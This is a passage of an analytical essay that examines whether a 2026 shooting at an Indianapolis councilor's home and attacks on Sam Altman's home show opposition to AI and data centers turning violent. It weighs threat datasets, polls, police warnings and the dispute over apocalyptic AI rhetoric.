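An attack on a data center isn't necessarily about AI, since data centers were a target before the AI backlash. In 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man who had allegedly plotted to blow up one in Virginia. He tried to get the explosives from an undercover FBI employee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers*.

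### What Princeton researchers have counted

The Bridging Divides Initiative, a nonpartisan research group at Princeton University that tracks political violence, keeps the most systematic record of threats against local officials. Its researchers search tens of thousands of news sources and add data from partners such as the Anti-Defamation League and the National League of Cities, according to the political science site Good Authority. They define a threat as one person communicating to another an intention to inflict injury, damage or other hostile action, and they also count harassment.

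By February 2026 the dataset contained more than 2,000 incidents, according to a presentation by Hiller (2026), the initiative's executive director. The group had also collected more than 6,500 survey responses from local elected officials and interviewed over 275. The surveys can capture threats that news reports miss because officials never make them public. Hiller reported that the dataset and the surveys showed the same trend, with hostility persistently high since 2022 and spikes around prominent events, including one after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

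*Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) reports that the initiative counted 14 percent more threats and harassment in 2024 than in 2023, and 74 percent more than in 2022. Those figures imply a rise of about 53 percent from 2022 to 2023. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, told Heatmap that threatening rhetoric about data centers had spiked since early 2024. Most of the increase in threats and harassment came before then, so data centers can't explain it.

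The Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2025) had recorded about 350 events for 2025 by the end of August, or nearly 44 a month. The initiative's first count for March 2026 was only 15, but first counts are low because later updates add more events to each month. The fairer comparison is with the first count for August 2025, which was nearly 20 and suggests a much smaller decline.

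The Bridging Divides Initiative's published summaries do not give the share of events related to data centers or AI. Any such share would be a minimum, because most of the March 2026 events in its *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) had motives that were unknown or that researchers had not classified.

The best available evidence of an increase is Shannon Hiller's statement to The Hill in the week after the firebombing that "we're seeing an uptick in cases of harassment and threats around this issue." She gave no figures, and she said that growing contention over data centers did not necessarily mean more violence would follow. Her group is well placed to notice an increase, which could occur even while overall threats were falling, as they did from February to March. But the first monthly count was 15, so two or three more cases would look like an uptick. Her statement is good evidence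 that the problem was growing, but it gives little indication of its size.

A second project, the Impact Project's Security Map, shows threats to local public servants rising by 2,030 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to beSpacific's *Security Map collects, synthesizes, visualizes data on violent threats*. An increase that large usually means the starting number was tiny, and better record-keeping could account for some of the growth. The map also uses the Princeton data, so it doesn't independently confirm Princeton's findings. It covers librarians, school board members, election workers and others who have nothing to do with data centers.

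### Threats online

From July 2025 to July 2026, Soufan Center researchers used automated and manual searches to collect posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit. They found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence, but these were a small fraction of all posts opposing data centers. Most of the direct threats were against buildings and equipment, and only a small minority were against councilors, planning commissions or companies.

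The volume of opposition rose sharply in April 2026 and stayed higher, while threats came in short bursts. Many threats were vague, naming "a data center" or "everyone involved" instead of a particular place or person, and some were only images of fire or guillotines posted under an announcement. The researchers judged much of this to be rhetorical.

Their choice of platforms probably left out some of the most relevant threats. The Imperial County arrest and the Salix investigation both arose from Facebook posts, and in local Facebook groups, neighbors argue about a particular project and know the officials by name. After the Indianapolis shooting, Heatmap found that the top comment in a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers" began "Good. They should be afraid," and had almost 640 likes. Liking such a comment shows approval of a shooting that has already happened, but it is much weaker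 evidence that the person would commit one.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* suggests more useful warning signs: a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and steps toward one. By that standard, the alleged White House plot was far more alarming than almost anything in the social media data.

### Warnings from law enforcement

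Police agencies were circulating warnings about threats to data centers before the April attacks. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which covers the Philadelphia area, warned that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. The center is one of 80 fusion centers, offices that share intelligence among federal, state and local police. Its analysts based the warning on news reports and social media posts, and acknowledged "a lack of specific information" about plans to attack data centers in the area, according to *Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online*.

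Wired obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, some of which referred to "anti-technology extremists," according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. One report predicted that AI disruption over the next five years could lead to mass protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity." As of late May 2026, the agencies had not used the term "anti-tech extremism" in any public document, according to Turning Point's *US Law Enforcement Prepares for "Anti-Tech" Unrest* (2026).

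*US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* reported a warning from analysts in western Pennsylvania that foreign governments, criminals and several kinds of extremists "may target US data centers." The warning is so broad that it is almost impossible to disprove. Police can use it to know what to watch for, but it isn't evidence that anyone is planning an attack.

Maryland's fusion center, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, circulated a summary of WRTV's story on the Gibson shooting, *'No Data Centers'*, and the KPBS report on the Imperial County arrest. It added no assessment of its own to either. Treating a news story and the center's summary of it as separate signs of danger would count the same event twice.

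### What the polls measure

Far more Americans dislike AI or oppose data centers than have made threats over either. Angelo did not name the pollster when citing the early 2026 poll, which found that more voters viewed AI negatively than favorably. The other results below come from Aruba Today's *U.S. mayors push back against data center boom as AI backlash grows*, PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026) and the Newsweek story of June 19, 2026.

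| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited by Angelo, April 2026 | Registered voters | Opinion of AI | 26% favorable, 46% negative |
| NBC News | Registered voters | AI's risks and benefits | 57% said the risks outweigh the benefits |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Increased use of AI in daily life | Half more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021 |
| Economist/YouGov | Americans | Speed of AI's progress | More than 70% said too fast |
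| Gallup | Ages 14 to 29 | Feelings about AI | 22% excited, down 14 points in a year; 31% angry, up 9 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Americans | Data center construction in their area | About 70% opposed, 48% strongly; 7% strongly in favor |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Americans | Fast pace of data center construction | About a third approved |

Local data centers are less popular than AI. In one survey, about 70 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their area, while in another, 46 percent of registered voters had a negative view of AI. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap is only approximate, but it fits the objections in Martindale-Brightwood, which were mostly about pollution, noise and electric bills.

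These questions were about AI and construction, so the answers can't be used to measure the threat of violence. If 48 percent of adults strongly oppose a local data center, that is well over 100 million people. Those making threats would be a minute fraction of that group, even if police had never heard of nine out of ten threats. Violence depends on a few unusual people, and a poll of about a thousand respondents may not include any of them. Either average hostility or the number of people prepared to shoot at a house could rise without the other changing.

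Strong opponents can also act without violence, often successfully. After the city council in Festus, Missouri, approved a data center, voters replaced every incumbent who was up for reelection. Local opposition disrupted 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count reported in Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*. A person who told Gallup they were strongly opposed might sign a petition, vote against a councilor or do nothing.

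A survey that asked directly about violence would come closer, but its results would need careful interpretation. Some respondents would call an attack justified without being willing to commit one, and others would answer carelessly or as a joke. When very few people sincerely hold a view, a small number of careless or joking answers can make it look several times more common than it is.

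## Whether the shooting shows the AI backlash turning violent

The Gibson shooting and the firebombing and gunfire in San Francisco have less in common than some press coverage suggested. On April 7, the day after the Gibson shooting, Angelo wrote in Fortune that the backlash to AI infrastructure had "just turned violent." A week later, after the San Francisco incidents, other writers grouped all three as a reaction against AI.

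| | Indianapolis, April 6 | San Francisco, April 10 | San Francisco, April 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Front door of Gibson's home | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Unclear; the car stopped near Altman's property |
| Stated grievance | "No Data Centers" | AI could cause human extinction | None |
| Evidence of motive | The note, and the timing after the April 1 hearing | A document police found on the suspect, and his online posts | None published |
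| Suspect | None named | Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20 | Two people, aged 25 and 23 |
| Legal outcome | No arrest reported | State and federal charges; not guilty plea in the state case; no trial date reported | Booked for negligent discharge of a firearm; no charging decision reported |

The two people arrested over the April 12 gunfire were released from jail while police were still investigating, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. Their release does not clear them, since suspects are often released while prosecutors decide on charges.

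Only the first two incidents came with a stated grievance, and the grievances were different. Building the Metrobloks data center somewhere else would resolve most of the complaints in Martindale-Brightwood, but it would not address Moreno-Gama's concern about human extinction, because an AI capable of causing it could run anywhere.

### The case for escalation

*After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune on April 14, made the boldest claim. It said the attacks on Altman showed "an escalating pattern of violence" and described the Indianapolis shooting as an earlier part of that pattern. Two days later, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026), also in Fortune, said this sentiment was "starting to turn violent."

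There is some evidence for this. Until April, people who disliked AI had mostly signed open letters, gone on strike or protested, and the most serious incident at OpenAI had been a threat. Then, within five days, someone shot at the home of a politician who supported a data center, and someone else firebombed the home of the most recognizable executive in AI.

*Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) found that almost all comments on Instagram and TikTok supported the attacker, including "Based do it again." Older commentators mostly wished Altman well. People who expect approval for an attack may be easier to recruit or inspire, although those who comment on such posts are not a representative sample of the public.

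Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attacks resembled the upheaval of the Second Industrial Revolution, from the late 1800s to the early 1900s, when people moved from farms to dangerous factories and came to resent the industrialists who owned them. He said technology had again moved faster than institutions, and Altman had become "kind of the face of AI." Last time, he said, it took "about 50 years to figure it out, and two world wars." But Tomic also said the attacker was most likely just a disturbed individual. Events from one week in April can't confirm a comparison that covers decades of unrest.

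A pattern of escalation needs several incidents of the same kind that become more frequent or more serious. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article cited four events. There is good evidence that the firebombing had an anti-AI motive. For the Indianapolis shooting, the evidence of such a motive is three words and the timing. The third event was the April 12 gunfire, and Quiroz-Gutierrez acknowledged that nobody knew whether the suspects had targeted Altman. In the fourth, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed incumbents over a data center, which is legitimate political opposition, not violence.

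The incidents did not clearly become more serious either. The Indianapolis shooter fired about 13 bullets into an occupied house, while in the last of the three incidents, police booked two people for negligently discharging a gun.

In the Justice Department's announcement of the federal charges against Moreno-Gama, the FBI's Matt Cobo described an "escalation from intent to action." He was referring to Moreno-Gama's alleged move from wanting to hurt people to trying to do it, not to a wider trend.

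Angelo offered a different context for the Gibson shooting, perhaps unintentionally. The same article mentioned the assassination of Charlie Kirk and the two attempts on Donald Trump's life before the 2024 election, and described political violence as rising generally. If so, the person who shot at Gibson's door may be part of a wider trend of Americans attacking politicians, with data centers as the local issue that prompted the attack. The note is as consistent with that explanation as with the AI backlash turning violent.

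### Did one attack lead to another?

The four days between the two attacks are weak evidence that they were connected. Two attacks on random days of a year would fall within four days of each other only about 2 percent of the time, but reporters picked out this pair afterward from a longer list of threats and plots. If ten incidents were scattered at random over a year, at least two would fall within four days of each other about 65 percent of the time.

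Moreno-Gama also probably wasn't imitating the Indianapolis shooting, since he checked into his San Francisco hotel on the day news of it came out. He was already angry by December 3, 2025, when he wrote on PauseAI's Discord server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. He could still have read about Gibson during his four days in California and been encouraged by it, but the FBI's description of the document he was carrying doesn't mention Gibson or data centers.

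If Moreno-Gama was imitating anyone, it was more likely Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Moreno-Gama had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs." That would connect the firebombing to a killing over health insurance rather than to a zoning dispute in Indiana.

The April 12 gunfire is a more plausible case of copying, since it happened near the same house two days after the firebombing. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* described it as a second attack and reported growing fears of copycats. OpenAI, which had good reason to take a threat to Altman seriously, said the shooting had nothing to do with him. Until someone publishes evidence of a motive, the shooting can't count as evidence for or against imitation.

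The two attacks could also share a cause without one having led to the other. AI was in the news constantly that spring, and both attackers may have been reacting to the coverage. But the commission's vote on April 1 is enough to explain the timing of the Indianapolis shooting.

### Most opposition is peaceful

Axios also wrote that there was "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date." In *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, published in The Verge, Feiner wrote that the vast majority of critiques and demonstrations against AI had been nonviolent, and gave protests, local resistance to data centers and hunger strikes as examples.

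Notable incidents of threats or harassment have been rare compared with the amount of organized opposition to data centers. According to counts that Roytburg collected, at least 142 groups in 24 states were organizing against data centers, and local opposition led to the cancellation of 25 projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Feiner found only "a handful" of notable incidents over several years in Princeton's database of threats and harassment. In one, masked protesters went to the home of a utility board member in Ypsilanti, Michigan, over a planned computing facility, and one of them allegedly smashed a printer on the lawn.

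The two outlets disagreed with Fortune less than these lines suggest. Axios called the attacks a "potential turning point" and put the Gibson shooting under the words "Violent AI opposition has surfaced elsewhere." Feiner wrote that the limited evidence suggested "an escalation of the backlash." Both claims can be true, because almost all opposition can be peaceful while the number of violent attacks rises from zero to two or three, and even one attack can kill someone.

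With so few attacks, a rise would have been hard to see in mid-April even if it was happening. "No clear trend" therefore does not show that officials like Gibson were safe.

Later events in Indianapolis are better evidence for the peaceful account. The push for a moratorium followed months of protests at city meetings (Anderson, 2026, *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium*), and McDaniel reported that people in the public assembly room cheered when councilors passed it. Residents with a serious grievance, some of whom had lost badly on April 1, kept using meetings, lawsuits and elections for the rest of the year. If the shooting had started a violent campaign in the city, there should have been some sign of it by then.

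Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Feiner he hoped the attacks would be "a constructive wake up call" for companies and policymakers. He didn't excuse the attackers, but he said the attacks suggested that something was off, "and not just in the heads" of those responsible.

### Altman's appeal and the attack on "doomers"

Altman responded to the firebombing with a blog post and a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would discourage the next attacker. "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified," he wrote, because society was going through perhaps its largest change ever. He welcomed good-faith criticism but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to try to have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally."

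Altman also seemed to put some of the blame on The New Yorker, which days earlier had published a long investigation in which many people who had worked with him said they distrusted him. He wrote that someone had warned him this "incendiary article" made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed the warning aside, he wrote, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives." Feiner reported that after a critic objected on X, Altman called "incendiary" a bad word choice and said he wished he hadn't used it. He was right to take it back, because nothing published about Moreno-Gama suggests that he was reacting to the article, and Moreno-Gama had been posting about the dangers of AI long before it appeared.

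Others blamed people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, whom critics call "doomers." Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and tech investor, wrote on X that the people giving these warnings needed to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies,'" he added, misquoting the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

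Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a broader criticism. He told The San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." He complained about both doomers and enthusiasts who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolors in a beach house. In remarks quoted in Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (2026), he said the industry needed to do "a much better job" of explaining how AI would benefit people. As the company's chief lobbyist, Lehane has an interest in treating fear of its product as a communication problem, though he could be right that some of it is.

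The most detailed accusation came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whose newsletter, AI Panic, criticizes warnings of AI catastrophe. After reading some of Moreno-Gama's Discord posts, she concluded that he had gone through "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk, according to the NonZero Newsletter. She told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for an attack. She did not accuse the prominent doomers of advocating violence.

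This explanation is plausible for Moreno-Gama, given what he allegedly wrote and whom he allegedly attacked. It is harder to say how much the rhetoric contributed. Millions of people have heard the same warnings, and almost none have attacked anyone. If he was psychotic at the time, as his lawyer says, the warnings may have shaped the content of his psychosis without causing it.

Another problem with Weiss-Blatt's argument is that it would apply even if the warnings were accurate. Someone who believes that a technology could kill everyone has a strong reason to say so, and has to weigh the chance that one listener will react violently against the harm that keeping quiet could do. Critics who think the danger is imaginary see no harm in keeping quiet. Much of the argument over rhetoric is therefore a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous, which can't be resolved by pointing to the attacks.

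### The companies' own warnings

Many of the starkest warnings about AI have come from the people building it. In 2014, Elon Musk, who later cofounded OpenAI, said that AI developers were "summoning the demon." Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, pointed out that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

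Newton found it hard to see how executives who still believed all this could calm the debate. He also noted that Altman had called for democratic oversight of AI while OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and backed an Illinois one that would limit its liability. He argued that people who think they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, so blocking those laws increases the danger. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the quotations he uses are on the public record.

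Nolan and Gizmodo went further, suggesting that fear had helped the companies. Nolan called it "pretty effective marketing," and Gizmodo described the warnings as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction. Some people inside the industry also objected. Nolan quoted an X user known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the labs were burning "the commons on public trust in ai" to win minor points against each other.

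The companies' predictions weaken the case against the doomers more than they support one against the companies. Someone who came to fear extinction in 2024 could have gotten the idea from Yudkowsky or from Altman, and no published evidence shows which. Taken literally, Krishnan's complaint about people who warn of extinction would also apply to Altman, whose house Moreno-Gama is accused of attacking.

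The argument was still going on July 6, when Tech Policy Press published *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026). Abrams opened with the trailer for a documentary in which tech industry figures talk about humanity's "last mistake" and about children who may not reach high school. By then, people commonly attributed such language to both the industry and its critics.

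None of this does much to explain the Indianapolis shooting. The person who left the note did not mention AI, and very little of the argument at the hearings before the shooting was about AI. Altman's critics and defenders often cited the Gibson shooting to show how serious the problem had become, then argued about rhetoric that has no known connection to the shooting.

### How AI safety groups replied

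The groups under criticism quickly condemned the firebombing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The institute organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and is the largest single funder of PauseAI.

PauseAI had more to explain because Moreno-Gama had used its server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reported that he had never attended an event and that the group banned him after the attack. It also acknowledged that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban, but stopped once the group realized investigators might need them.

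Stop AI, which favors civil disobedience, said he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. Both groups' accounts are self-interested, but this one is specific. If it is accurate, he was already thinking about violence and found that an organized group would not tolerate talk of it.

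That fits the groups' main defense. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do," and PauseAI wrote that without peaceful campaigns there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone." But the groups can't always calm frightened people down. Sam Kirchner, whose alleged threats led to the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025, had been involved in PauseAI before Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, said she had thrown him and his Stop AI cofounder out because they wanted to break the law.

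Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaign groups together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He cited the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who turned to violence after their complaints about machines were ignored. He said that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, extremism, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

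In *Only law can prevent extinction* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky answered the charge that his views lead logically to violence. He accepted that AI could kill everyone but denied that attacking anyone would help. If one executive or company disappeared, he argued, others would buy the same chips and carry on. He thought only an international ban that applied everywhere could work. "You can kill one hundred puppies and still not save your kid," he wrote, meaning that an act isn't useful just because it is terrible.

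He does support force by governments. Under the treaty he wants, states could destroy an illegal data center with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He considers this different from a firebombing because people can learn the law in advance and avoid the violence by obeying it. Critics may find that alarming, but the proposal would not authorize attacks by individuals.

Readers found weak points in the essay. One quoted a line from the criminal complaint in which Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that, since he was urging others to kill, he "must lead by example." If he hoped to start a campaign of attacks, saying that one executive is replaceable does not fully answer him. Another reader was uneasy that the essay said so much about whether terrorism works and so little about it being wrong. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* gives more weight to the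 moral objection, describing such attacks as contrary to the group's aims but, "more to the point," morally wrong.

Newton called the violence "terrifying, morally wrong, and completely ineffectual," and wrote that a few stray bullets would not stop the spread of AI. He was right about the immediate result in Indianapolis, where the council let the Metrobloks project through anyway. His suggestion that the perpetrators were too disturbed to see that violence wouldn't work is weaker, because nobody outside the investigation can judge the state of mind of the person who shot at Gibson's house.

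Whether violence actively damages a cause is less certain. One of Yudkowsky's readers summarized a 2021 meta-analysis (Orazani et al.) of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Reading about a nonviolent protest raised support for its cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about a violent one had no clear effect (estimate -0.04, confidence interval -0.19 to 0.12). The experiments were about protests, though, and shooting at a house where a child is sleeping would probably repel more people than a riot would.

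### A dispute about one neighborhood

Another view is that the Indianapolis dispute was never mainly about AI. Residents mostly implied this by complaining about pollution, race and their lack of a say. They would have raised much the same objections to a smelter or a truck depot.

Roytburg wrote that resistance to data centers elsewhere was also "less about existential AI risk and more about typical kitchen-table complaints," such as utility bills, noise and property values. Opponents raised water use as a top concern in more than 40 percent of contested projects. Alex Hanna, a researcher who studies the social effects of AI, told Roytburg that most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who were promised one thing and got another. In Hanna's view, grouping them with people who fear extinction misses why they are angry.

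Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion from the opposite side. He wrote that banning a data center from one state might keep electricity cheaper there for a while but would not stop the end of the world. A person who thinks like Moreno-Gama has little reason to care about the 14-acre site on North Sherman Drive, and attacking Altman would do little to help a resident worried about diesel fumes.

This is the best account of the dispute, but it is only indirect evidence about the shooting. Most opponents of the project objected to pollution and a lack of consent, though people who shoot at houses are not a random sample of opponents. The shooter might have cared about the neighborhood, hated AI, hated Gibson or believed something no one at the hearings had said.

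The note's wording does not show whether its writer objected only to the Sherman Drive project or had a wider grievance. "No Data Centers" might suggest the latter, since the note could have said "No Metrobloks," but it is also an obvious protest slogan, and opponents across the country use such slogans against individual projects. Even Metrobloks had presented AI as only one possible use of its building.

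Some of the disagreement is about what "AI backlash" means. Because of the note, the Gibson shooting is part of the backlash almost by definition if the term covers opposition to data centers for any reason, but there is no direct evidence that it was motivated by hostility to AI itself. Several of the April articles used the broader meaning to include Indianapolis, then switched to the narrower one by attributing the violence to fears about jobs or extinction.

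These shortcuts are possible because the shooter has not been identified. Writers could describe attackers as young, disturbed or radicalized online because they knew something about Moreno-Gama. That description then spread to the shooter at Gibson's home, whose age, health, address and reading habits are unknown.
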